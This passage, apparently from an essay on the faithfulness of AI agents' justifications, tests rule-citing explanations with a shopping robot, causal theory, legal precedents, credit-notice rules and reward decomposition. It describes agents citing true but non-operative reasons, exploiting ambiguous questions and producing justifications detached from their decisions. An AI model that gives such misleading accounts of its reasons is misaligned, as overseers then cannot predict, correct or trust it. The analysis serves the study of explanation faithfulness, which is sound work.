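A tester could instead measure how much deleting the theft rule changes the scores. A's lead over B falls from 2 to −3 for the single-restraint robot, from 7 to 2 for the double-restraint robot and from 2.5 to 2 for the weak-rule robot. These drops of 5, 5 and 0.5 equal the theft rule's weights. This measure shows how much the rule counts, but it gives the same figure for the single-restraint robot, whose choice depended on the rule, and the double-restraint robot, whose choice did not. Statistical measures of faithfulness that average such shifts over many decisions have the same limitation.

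### When either of two causes would have been enough

The double-restraint robot poses a problem for any test that relies on deletion alone. The robot still chooses A if only the theft rule or only the learned term is deleted, so by this test neither explains the choice. But if both are deleted, the robot chooses B.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. Either alone would have burned down the forest, so removing just one of them would not have saved it.

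Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle such cases with structural equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and replacing one equation while leaving the rest unchanged shows what would have happened otherwise. Under their definition, something can count as a cause if the effect would depend on it in some contingency. Without the lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the lightning. The definition excludes contingencies that interfere with what actually happened.

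Halpern's later version is stricter. It allows a tester to hold other variables at the values they actually had, but not to give them new ones. *X* = *x* is a cause of an outcome φ if both occurred, and if there is another value *x*′ and a set of variables *W*, with actual values *w*, such that

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ

Here *M* is the model, *u* stands for the background circumstances, and the arrows mean "set to". The formula means that if *X* had been different while *W* stayed as it was, the outcome would not have occurred. *X* can consist of several events, but every one must be needed for the condition to hold.

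By this definition, the match and the lightning together caused the fire, and each is "part of a cause". The theft rule is likewise part of the cause of the double-restraint robot's choice of A, because without both the rule and the learned term, B would score 0 and A would score −1. The robot would answer accurately if it said that B would have been stealing and that it would have chosen A even without the rule.

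Halpern's change also matters for the weak-rule robot. Suppose a model allows the learned term's advantage for A to lie anywhere between 0 and 3. At 0.7, A would score −0.3 and B −0.5, so A would win only because of the theft rule. The older definition permits this contingency, so it counts the rule as a cause. The newer definition keeps the advantage at its actual value of 3, where the rule changes nothing, so it does not count the rule as a cause. The newer definition gives the better answer here, since the older one makes the robot's citation true because of a number that was never in the program.

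*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements, including one by Sander Beckers in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. This is close to the sufficiency test. The double-restraint robot's two rules are sufficient for A, but not without the theft rule. The weak-rule robot has no sufficient set that needs the theft rule.

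Citing only one of two sufficient causes can mislead. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl consider two arsonists whose matches would each have burned down the forest, and they accept either arsonist alone as an explanation. By that standard, the double-restraint robot could cite the theft rule alone. But a listener could easily and wrongly infer that the robot would steal without that rule, which matters if the listener is deciding whether the robot still needs it.

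### When one cause gets there first

Pre-emption is a related pattern in which one cause acts and so prevents another from acting. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test, though everyone agrees that she broke the bottle.

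A robot can have this structure if it checks its rules before it consults anything learned. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does this, using ordered rules to filter out forbidden actions. Suppose a shopping robot works this way and has the double-restraint robot's learned term. Its rule check discards plan B, so the learned term never scores B. If someone deletes the rule, the learned term scores B below A, and the robot chooses A again. By the deletion test, the rule made no difference, even though the rule check alone eliminated B in the original decision.

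Halpern solves the bottle case by adding variables for two intermediate events, Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and Billy's rock hitting it. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause. For the robot, one variable would record whether the rule check discarded B, and another whether the learned term rejected it. The learned term did not reject B, because the rule check had already discarded it. If that fact is held fixed and the rule is removed, nothing excludes B, so the rule was a cause of the choice and the learned term was not.

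Reaching this verdict requires knowing the order of events inside the program. Someone who could switch the rule and the learned term on and off, but see only the robot's choices, could not distinguish this robot from the double-restraint robot, which adds the two concerns together.

Whether one event counts as a cause of another also depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that one event may cause another in one model and not in a closely related one. They consider this an advantage because the dispute then becomes about which model better represents the situation. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of causation right, and hopes only to show that one is useful. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) presents a case in which the Halpern–Pearl account arguably fails to distinguish preemption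 from overdetermination correctly.

Engineers can look up the variables of a planner they wrote, but they have to choose the variables for a neural network, and they then face the same two patterns. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that researchers who disable one component of a network at a time can miss causes that have a substitute. Some language models contain "backup heads", components that take over a task when another component stops working, and Mueller classes these as pre-emption. Testing every combination of components would catch these cases, but 20 components have more than a million combinations. Mueller therefore recommends also activating a component that was inactive and checking whether the behaviour appears, which is a kind of sufficiency test.

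Mueller notes that, at the time of writing, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add together, so removing one makes a measurable difference.

Dependence doesn't always carry over from one step of an explanation to the next. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder and wouldn't have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a robot might join the queue at the till because of its rule against theft, and leave the shop because it reached the front of the queue. Its leaving didn't depend on the rule, since without the rule it would have left sooner. When a justification links a rule to an action through several steps,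 we therefore have to check whether the action depended on the rule, not just whether each step depended on the one before.

### The answer depends on the alternative

People who ask "why did you do that?" usually have an alternative in mind, often without stating it. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

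The alternative also matters in a deletion test. Suppose the single-restraint robot has a third option:

| Plan | What the robot does | Full score | Theft rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buys the glasses | −1 | −1 |
| B | Buys the glasses and steals the watch | −3 | 2 |
| C | Buys the watch | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Plan C loses 1 point for the missing glasses and, let us say, another 0.5 from the learned term.

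If someone deletes the theft rule, the robot switches from A to B, so the rule was necessary for A. But a user who asks why the robot bought the glasses and not the watch is comparing A with C. Neither plan involves theft, and A scores 0.5 higher than C with or without the rule, entirely because of the learned term. "Because of my rule against theft" would pass the ordinary deletion test and still be the wrong answer. To avoid this mistake, the test should offer the agent only the two plans being compared.

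Miller makes the same point with a program that classifies insects and spiders by their features. In his simplified scheme, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but bees have a stinger and four wings, while flies have no stinger and two wings. Having six legs is a cause of the answer "bee", because the program would give another answer for any other number. But it doesn't explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", since flies also have six legs. The stinger and the number of wings explain that. Similarly, in the shop, the theft rule is a cause of the decision but doesn't explain the choice between the glasses and the watch.

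Miller's definition builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that an answer to "why *P* and not *Q*?" should cite a cause of *P* that has no counterpart in the history of not-*Q*. This makes contrastive questions easier to answer in one respect. Someone who knows only that the insect in the picture has four wings can say why it isn't a fly, without knowing what else caused the program's answer.

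A reason that favours two options equally can't explain the choice between them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door because she is hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning.

An agent could exploit this ambiguity. If a user asks, "Why did you buy the glasses?", the robot can truthfully cite a rule that explains why it didn't also steal the watch, even though the user wanted to know why it didn't buy the watch. Stating the alternative in the answer ("I bought the glasses and didn't also take the watch, because ...") would show the user which question the robot had answered.

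What counts as an explanation also depends on what the user already knows. Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a fact that the listener is not certain of and that would be a cause if true. Someone who already knows that a patient worked with asbestos learns nothing from hearing it, but may need to hear how asbestos fibres lead to lung cancer. Similarly, a user who knows the robot's rules may need to hear that it could not afford the watch.

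### What deletion does to the agent

All these tests assume that someone can remove a rule without changing the rest of the agent. Structural equations make the same assumption, because each equation represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without affecting the others.

A planner with a list of rules comes close to this ideal, but deleting one of its rules can still give a misleading result. Suppose the original shopping robot, for which the glasses and the watch tie, also has a rule against entering the storeroom, which neither purchase involves. Deleting that rule takes one machine out of the planner, which might change the order in which the program lists its options and so make it break the tie in favour of the watch. By the deletion test, the robot would then have bought the glasses because of the storeroom rule. Davidson recognised that causation is not enough in the human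 case either, since a suitable reason can cause an action without being the reason for it. For the robot, a tester can also require that the rule's own penalty account for the change.

Deleting a rule from a trained agent can also put it in situations for which its training did not prepare it. If the single-restraint robot trained with its theft rule in force, it may never have carried out plan B, so its learned value of 2 for B would be extrapolated from other trips. The test would show what the robot does when it acts on that guess. The problem can be more severe inside neural networks. In an example that Mueller takes from Neel Nanda, the activity of two neurons always lies somewhere on a circle. Setting both neurons to their average, a common way to disable them, puts them at the centre of the circle, a state the network never enters on its own. Boghossian's objection to Blackburn, that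 we may learn little about an agent from what a very different one would do, applies here.

The most serious difficulty arises when the agent has absorbed the rule during training. Suppose the single-restraint robot has no theft rule, but its learned term was trained with a 5-point penalty for theft, so plan B gets −3 from that term instead of 2. The totals are still −1 for A and −3 for B, so the robot makes the same choice by the same margin. But it has no separate theft rule to delete, because the penalty for stealing is mixed with everything else in the learned −3.

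Absorbing a rule in training can also make that one rule look like two causes. The double-restraint robot's learned term favours the honest plan by 3 points, possibly because the robot trained under a rule against theft. If so, deleting the written rule changes nothing because the robot has already learned to act as the rule requires.

A tester could train the robot again without the penalty. If the new robot steals, the penalty affected how the first one turned out. This would help explain why the first robot doesn't steal in general, but not what decided its choice on this trip. Retraining also can't show which rule the robot learned. The same penalty might teach one robot not to steal and another only to avoid the alarm, and either might have stolen if trained without it.

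Testers can instead leave the agent unchanged and change the facts that the rule mentions. They could make the watch a free gift, so that taking it is no longer theft, or switch off the alarm and leave the price tag on. A robot that takes the watch only when it is free responds to whether the watch must be paid for, while one that takes it whenever the alarm is off responds to the alarm. But each trial distinguishes only between the rules that the tester thought to compare.

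## The view that a justification need not report how the decision was made

A user can check whether the shopping robot did anything wrong without deleting its rules or having access to its program. The receipt shows that the robot paid for the glasses, and the watch is still on the shelf. The rule against theft doesn't forbid buying the glasses or leaving the watch, so the robot's rules allowed the trip.

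On the third view, a justification is an argument from norms and facts that the action was permitted or right. It succeeds if the norms are in force, the facts are true and the conclusion follows, regardless of how the decision was made. Mathematicians treat proofs this way, and a proof is no worse for having come to someone in a dream. Similarly, Dold and colleagues' verifier confirms that a plan is optimal without retracing the planner's search.

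This view applies even to agents that contain no separate rule to delete, which is a large practical advantage. It also avoids the puzzles about overdetermination. The double-restraint robot and the weak-rule robot differ in whether the theft rule was enough to keep them honest, but both chose the honest plan, and the same argument shows in both cases that the plan was allowed.

A justification must still cover every norm that applies to the case. A robot that took a watch from a shop without paying could truthfully cite its rule to bring the user everything they want, but the theft would be wrong because a stronger rule forbids it. Someone checking a justification therefore needs the full list of norms and their priorities, but not a record of how the agent used them.

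### Reasons that favour an act and reasons that move the agent

Philosophers call the considerations that count in favour of an act normative reasons, and the considerations for which someone actually did it motivating reasons. Suppose a doctor prescribes the right drug because its manufacturer pays a commission. The patient's illness is a normative reason for the prescription, but the doctor's motivating reason was the commission. The patient needs to hear about the illness to judge whether the drug was right, and about the commission to decide whether to see this doctor again.

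The word "because" blurs the difference between justifying a decision and reporting how it was made. "I did not take the watch because that would have been stealing" seems to give both a reason against taking the watch and the reason the robot left it. The robot that had only learned to avoid the door alarm could truthfully say that taking the watch would have been stealing, but not that it left the watch because of this. A defender of the third view could have robots drop the word "because", though many listeners would probably infer it anyway.

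Some designers want the two kinds of reason to coincide. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people who have already fallen in. The robot learns default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. If there is a person in the water, it has a duty to rescue them, and if there is a person on the bridge, it has a duty not to push them off. A priority order determines which duty comes first when the robot cannot fulfil both.

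Dargasz holds that such a robot's actions are morally justifiable because its behaviour conforms to duties that it infers by sound reasoning. This is a stricter condition than the third view's. If a robot pulled someone out of the river because its camera had classified them as a floating parcel, it would have done what the rescue rule requires. It could then cite that rule on the third view, but not on Dargasz's account, because it never inferred the duty.

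### The judge's hunch

Lawyers have argued about this for a century, because judges publish reasons for their decisions and some have admitted that they found the reasons after deciding. In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote that he would study all the material in a case, brood over it and wait for a hunch, "that intuitive flash of understanding" which connects the question to the decision. He cheerfully compared this to the method of Bridlegoose, a judge in Rabelais who reads all the papers carefully and then throws dice. Hutcheson worked out the reasoning afterwards, in the written opinion, to justify the hunch to himself and make it acceptable to his critics.

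Hutcheson's essay became a standard text of legal realism, a movement of American lawyers who distrusted courts' written opinions and wanted to study how courts act. A sceptic could conclude that if judges decide by hunch, the rules in their opinions have no effect on their decisions.

Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that this confuses two questions. He imagined a scientist who announces a vaccine against cancer and explains that he found it by writing possible chemical combinations on slips of paper, putting them in a hat and drawing one. The method is silly, but it has no bearing on whether the vaccine works. Wasserstrom called reaching a decision the "process of discovery" and defending it the "process of justification", and held that facts about how a decision was reached do not discredit its justification.

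His own standard for justifying a decision has two levels. The decision has to follow from a legal rule, and that rule has to be the most desirable one for the legal system to have and use. Neither requirement concerns what the judge was thinking when making the decision.

The comparison with the vaccine is most convincing when there is an independent test. A clinical trial gives the same result whatever the scientist says about the hat. Readers of a judge's opinion have no such test and can only check its argument. Where the law clearly settles a case, they can catch a bad opinion. Where the law would support either side, the judge could have written an equally sound opinion for the other party, so the loser learns very little from it about why they lost. The same problem arises with the shopping robot's tie between the glasses and the watch.

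Rules consulted after a tentative decision can still affect the outcome. Suppose a judge abandons any hunch that she cannot justify in writing. The rules limit which hunches can become decisions, even though they do not produce the hunches. A rule check like the one Baum and colleagues describe limits an agent in the same way. The agent's justification then supports the modest causal claim that the agent would not have acted as it did if the rules had forbidden it. The justification does not support this claim if the judge or agent would have gone ahead anyway and found something else to cite.

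### Cushman's defence of rationalisation

The psychologist Fiery Cushman goes further and argues that inventing reasons after acting can be useful. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), he describes people who act, then construct the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopt them.

Cushman's answer starts from the fact that habit, instinct and social norms guide behaviour as well as reasoning, and that each can carry useful information in a form that reasoning cannot use directly. For example, someone may habitually avoid a certain street at night without ever having thought about why. If they notice this and conclude that the street is dangerous, they can use that belief in planning or pass it on to a visitor. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. It is a fiction because it credits reasoning with something that habit did, and useful because it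 can improve later reasoning. He compares it to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from an agent's behaviour.

For the robot that avoids the door alarm, this would mean looking over its past trips, concluding that it must have a rule against theft, and adding that rule to its program. Its account of the earlier trips would be false, but its account of later trips could be true if the new rule affected how it chose them.

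Cushman's argument therefore supports invented reasons only if the habit contains something worth extracting and the agent adopts the reason it invents. A program that composes a justification for the user and then discards it gains no such benefit. Even when both conditions are met, the user, who asked about the trip that has already happened, would still get a false answer.

### Langley's justified agency

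Pat Langley's *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019) set researchers the goal of building agents that can justify what they do. Langley says an agent has justified agency if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of those norms.

Read literally, the definition sets two conditions but doesn't require any connection between them. An agent could meet the first by following the norms out of trained habit, and the second by using a separate program to describe its behaviour in the vocabulary of norms. The alarm-avoiding robot would meet the definition if it had a good text generator, for as long as the alarm worked.

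The word "explains" supports the opposite reading. Langley relates justified agency to two more basic abilities, following norms and explaining one's decisions. If the agent's explanations are to explain its decisions and not just defend them, the norms they mention must have had something to do with those decisions. This reading fits the proposal better, because otherwise the requirement to explain would only affect how the agent talks about its decisions. But the definition doesn't say what the link between norms and decisions has to be. A designer could satisfy it with the planner's own objective, as Kasenberg and colleagues do, or with a causal test, and a less strict designer could claim to satisfy it with neither.

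### Agencies and the grounds they gave

American courts review a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency based it on, whereas Wasserstrom would judge a vaccine without regard to how it was discovered. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company was being reorganised. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders, citing court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience of what happens when managers trade during a reorganisation, but the Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when making the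 order.

In the same opinion, the Court accepted that an appeal court may uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Agencies are different because Congress has given them choices to make, and a court that supplied a better reason would be making the choice itself. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result on grounds drawn from its experience. The Supreme Court, which had rejected that result on the original grounds, upheld it in 1947.

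*Chenery* concerns the grounds an agency gave at the time, and courts don't usually ask what officials were privately thinking. An agency could comply with it by stating a respectable reason that played no part in its decision. The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

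The Court held that the evidence before Ross could support asking the question. But the record showed that he had wanted to ask it since early in his tenure, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department made the request only after Ross's department approached it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the decision back.

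The ruling doesn't require officials to list every motive, because the Court said it could not reject a stated reason merely because an agency might also have had unstated ones. An official with two reasons, each sufficient, could satisfy the ruling by giving only one, much as the double-restraint robot could cite its theft rule. Ross's stated reason was more like the weak-rule robot's rule, which favoured the action but did not account for it. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. His position, which is close to the third view, lost by one vote.

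### Lenders and the reasons they used

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B puts into effect, entitles people refused credit to the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

In its official interpretation of this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of their car, the lender must say so rather than give a more plausible reason, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

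The reasons a lender must give also depend on how it reached the decision. Some lenders score an application by formula and then pass it to an employee. If the application passes scoring but the employee refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the formula had considered the same factors. So two applicants with identical records could be owed different reasons.

The duty is otherwise light. The lender need not explain how or why a factor affected the decision, so it may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

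These requirements have survived a year and a half of deregulation. In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the CFPB stated that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew the circulars in 2025 (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*), but the statute and the official interpretation did not change. A new rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results alone. It also narrowed a ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It left in place the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In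 October, two organisations sued to overturn its changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

That ban reveals a gap in the third view. Suppose a lender refuses someone because of their race, but their credit record is poor enough to have justified a refusal anyway. The lender could cite the record to show that a refusal was permissible, but this refusal was unlawful because the law forbids refusing someone because of race. When a norm concerns the grounds of an action, nobody can judge even a single act without knowing the agent's actual grounds. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that this can work only if the notice gives the real grounds. Otherwise a lender could name a harmless factor and conceal the one it used.

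Regulators have said less about how a bank should find the real grounds for a complicated model's decision. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that banks' legal duties stay the same, that opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain, and that the framework sets no enforceable standards. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework does not address models that turn down creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

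Colorado will instead require banks, from January 1, 2027, to show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant could find a false entry in that data but couldn't tell from the data alone whether the entry had affected the decision.

### How one bank's researchers picked the reasons

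Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing the reasons in these notices. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed it, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. A model estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will default, and the procedure uses the log-odds of that probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as the applicant's score, so a higher score means a higher risk of default. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile that the bank would approve, and divides the difference among the factors.

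To do this, it starts from the reference profile and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch raises the score. The result can depend on the order, so the procedure averages over all possible orders:

contribution of *g* = average over orders of [*s*(factors before *g*, and *g*) − *s*(factors before *g*)]

Here *s* is the score when the listed factors have the applicant's values and all other factors have the reference values. This is a version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The notice names the factors with the largest contributions.

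Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

| Factor | Contribution | Fall in score if corrected alone | Named in a two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|
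| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | No |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | No |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

Utilisation receives the full 4 points in the half of the orders where it switches after credit history, and nothing in the half where it switches first, so it averages 2. The notice therefore leaves out the two factors whose correction would help the most. Suppose the applicant's score was 3.5 points too high for approval, and the utilisation figure was a clerical error. Correcting that error alone would have got them the loan, but after reading the notice they would have checked their late payments instead.

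Ranking factors by the fall in score when each is corrected alone would repair this problem but fail in the opposite case. Such a ranking amounts to a deletion test for each factor. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit for it. The double-restraint robot's rule and its learned term are related in the same way. The bank's procedure divides the penalty equally, which at least gives both factors some credit.

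The choice of reference profile also matters. The researchers illustrate their procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input, though the procedure allows other profiles. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, since the notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused this person instead of approving them. One of the CFPB's example methods also uses applicants who only just passed. If people with three years of credit history regularly get loans, an applicant with three years did not fall short on that factor, but comparing them with someone who has fifteen could make credit history look like a principal reason for the refusal.

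The figures in the example are invented, so they don't show how often real notices miss a factor like the utilisation error. But the example does show that a lender can compute reasons directly from the model that made the decision and still have to choose what "principal" means. Shanklin and colleagues think such choices must depend on the purpose of the explanation, because accuracy alone doesn't determine them. They find considerations on both sides of how to treat joint effects, and no rule for deciding between them.

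### Judging the act or dealing with the agent

The third view is right about much. A sound argument from the norms and the facts is enough to settle whether a single completed act broke a norm, provided the norm concerns only what the agent did. In the doctor example, such an argument is enough for the patient to take the drug.

People often ask an agent for its reasons because they want to predict what it will do next. A robot that follows a rule against theft and a robot that pays only to avoid setting off the alarm can give the same sound defence of a purchase, but only the first is safe to send to a shop with a broken alarm. An owner could not tell from the defence which robot they had.

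Correcting a fault also requires knowing the actual reasons for the decision, whether the fault is a false entry in a credit record or a wrong norm in the agent. In Dargasz's design, a supervisor who sees the robot pass a drowning person can tell it that it had a reason to stop. The robot then adds the rescue rule, which helps determine what it does on later trips. A robot that wrote its justifications separately from its decisions could accept the same correction and cite the rule from then on, but still deliver its parcels without stopping to rescue anyone.

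## Whether the guarantee survives learned rewards, neural policies and approximate planning

The shopping robot's answers are faithful by construction because it plans from written rules, has an exact model of how its shop works and always finds the best trip. Few agents that learn meet all three conditions. Those that don't can often still cite a rule truthfully, but they may have to make a weaker claim about its role. How much weaker depends on where the learned or approximate part enters the decision.

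### A learned reward below the rules

The smallest change keeps the rules and adds a learned reward at a lower priority, where Kasenberg and colleagues put their penalty for extra steps. Suppose engineers add an estimate of the user's taste, fitted to past reactions, that scores the glasses 0.6 and the watch 0.4. The planner uses this estimate only when two trips tie on the rules at every priority.

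The reward estimate may be badly wrong, or come from a neural network nobody can interpret. The robot can still say that it didn't take both items because that would have been stealing, since no amount of learned reward outweighs a theft. The guarantee holds for every comparison that the rules decide.

The rules don't decide between the glasses and the watch. The original robot had no reason to give for that choice, but this one chose the glasses because its estimate of the user's taste favoured them. The explanation algorithm would still report only a tie, so a designer who wants the robot to give this reason has to add it. Even then the explanation would be limited, because the estimates of 0.6 for the glasses and 0.4 for the watch don't show which past reactions produced them. The robot would be wrong to cite a rule instead, for example that it must bring the user what they want, because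 that rule supported the watch just as much.

### A learned reward added to the rules

Other designers add everything into one score, as in the double-restraint robot. Either its theft rule or its learned term alone would have kept that robot from stealing, but the total doesn't show this. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues therefore track each kind of reward separately in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

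In reward decomposition, as they call the method, the agent learns a value for every component *c*, and these add up to the ordinary value of an action:

Q(*s*, *a*) = sum over all *c* of Q(*s*, *a*; *c*)

To compare two actions, the method subtracts component by component:

Δ(*c*) = Q(*s*, *a*₁; *c*) − Q(*s*, *a*₂; *c*)

A positive difference counts in favour of *a*₁ and a negative one against it. The same subtraction works for whole plans. The double-restraint robot chose plan A, which leaves one item behind, over plan B, which brings both but steals one:

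| Component | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|
| Rule against theft | +5 |
| Rule to bring everything | −1 |
| Learned term | +3 |

A long list of this kind would overwhelm a user, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a "minimal sufficient explanation". The method adds up the chosen option's disadvantages, which total 1 here. It then finds the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater, and if several sets are equally small, it takes the one with the largest sum. The theft rule's 5 and the learned term's 3 each exceed 1, so one reason is enough, and the method cites the theft rule because its advantage is larger.

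Without the theft rule, A would still lead by 3 − 1 = 2, so the choice did not depend on the rule the method cited. The calculation is correct, and the explanation is "sufficient" because the cited reason alone outweighs everything on the other side. The robot can truthfully say that its rule against theft was enough to outweigh the missing item, but not that it would have stolen without the rule.

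The method cites the same rule for the single-restraint robot, which would have stolen without it. That robot's learned term favours theft by 2, so the disadvantages come to 3, and the theft rule's 5 alone again exceeds them. A user who sees only the cited advantage can't tell the two robots apart. The full explanation also lists the disadvantages that made the cited advantage necessary, starting with the largest. For the single-restraint robot, that is the learned term, so the user would find out that the robot's learned preferences favour stealing. A designer could also subtract the rule's contribution from A's total lead and report whether A still wins.

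This last check works for A and B because each is a complete trip. It can fail for a single action, because an action's value includes what the agent will do afterwards under its present policy. Suppose a robot with the same two rules and no learned term has paid for the glasses and is standing beside the watch. It can either leave or pick up the watch, and the penalties are 0.1 for each step and 5 for a theft. If the robot picked up the watch, it would put the watch back before leaving, to avoid the theft penalty. Neither action leads to a theft, so the theft component is the same for both. The only difference is that picking up the watch adds two steps, so decomposition attributes the choice to the step penalty.

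Without the theft rule, the robot would pick up the watch and walk out with it, so the rule determined the robot's decision even though its difference is zero. Because calculating the difference doesn't reveal this, a tester has to delete the rule and plan again.

The same effect may explain a finding by Juozapaitis and colleagues. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, using a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing safely and several "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning. These included rewards for getting closer to the landing pad and penalties for high speed. The shaping rewards almost entirely governed the agent's decisions, even near the ground, where the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most.

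The answer "I fired the engine to avoid a crash" would have been plausible but, by this analysis, wrong. However, if the agent would have recovered after either action, the crash component would be nearly equal for both, and the penalty may have mattered more than the comparison shows.

Component values can themselves also be wrong. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, trains each component as if that component alone would choose every later action. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stopped directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. The value of its gold component included some gold bars that the agent could still fetch if it didn't end the game by taking the treasure. The agent never fetched them, so the value counted reward that it never received.

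Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component using the action that has the highest total value. If *a*⁺ is that action in the next state *s*′, each component's value moves towards

*R*(*c*) + γQ(*s*′, *a*⁺; *c*)

They proved that the components then converge to the correct values for the best policy, as long as the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, although the errors fell almost to zero in the grid world. Researchers still use the approach, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several systems that combine it with other kinds of explanation.

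Some philosophers would object that even correct values are not yet reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that reasons such as promises and harms come in different kinds, and that we should expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added up. Decomposition meets part of this objection by keeping the kinds apart until the final sum, but the robot still decides by that sum. It would steal if the learned term favoured plan B by more than 4 points. When it doesn't steal, then, it can truthfully say only that the penalty outweighed the gain, not that stealing was out of the question. Alcaraz advises against treating violations as a penalty on the reward because, if the reward has no upper limit, the agent may find one large enough to make a violation worthwhile.

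### A rule filter over a learned policy

Designers can also use the rules to remove options instead of including them in the sum. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, attaches such a filter to an agent that has already learned to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can also eat ghosts for 200 points each, and the researchers added a norm against eating them.

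Before every move, the normative supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts. A theorem prover then works out which of the five possible actions (four directions and stopping) would violate the norm. This requires constitutive norms, for example that moving north counts as eating a ghost when a scared ghost is within reach to the north. The supervisor removes the violating actions, and the learned policy picks the remaining action with the highest value.

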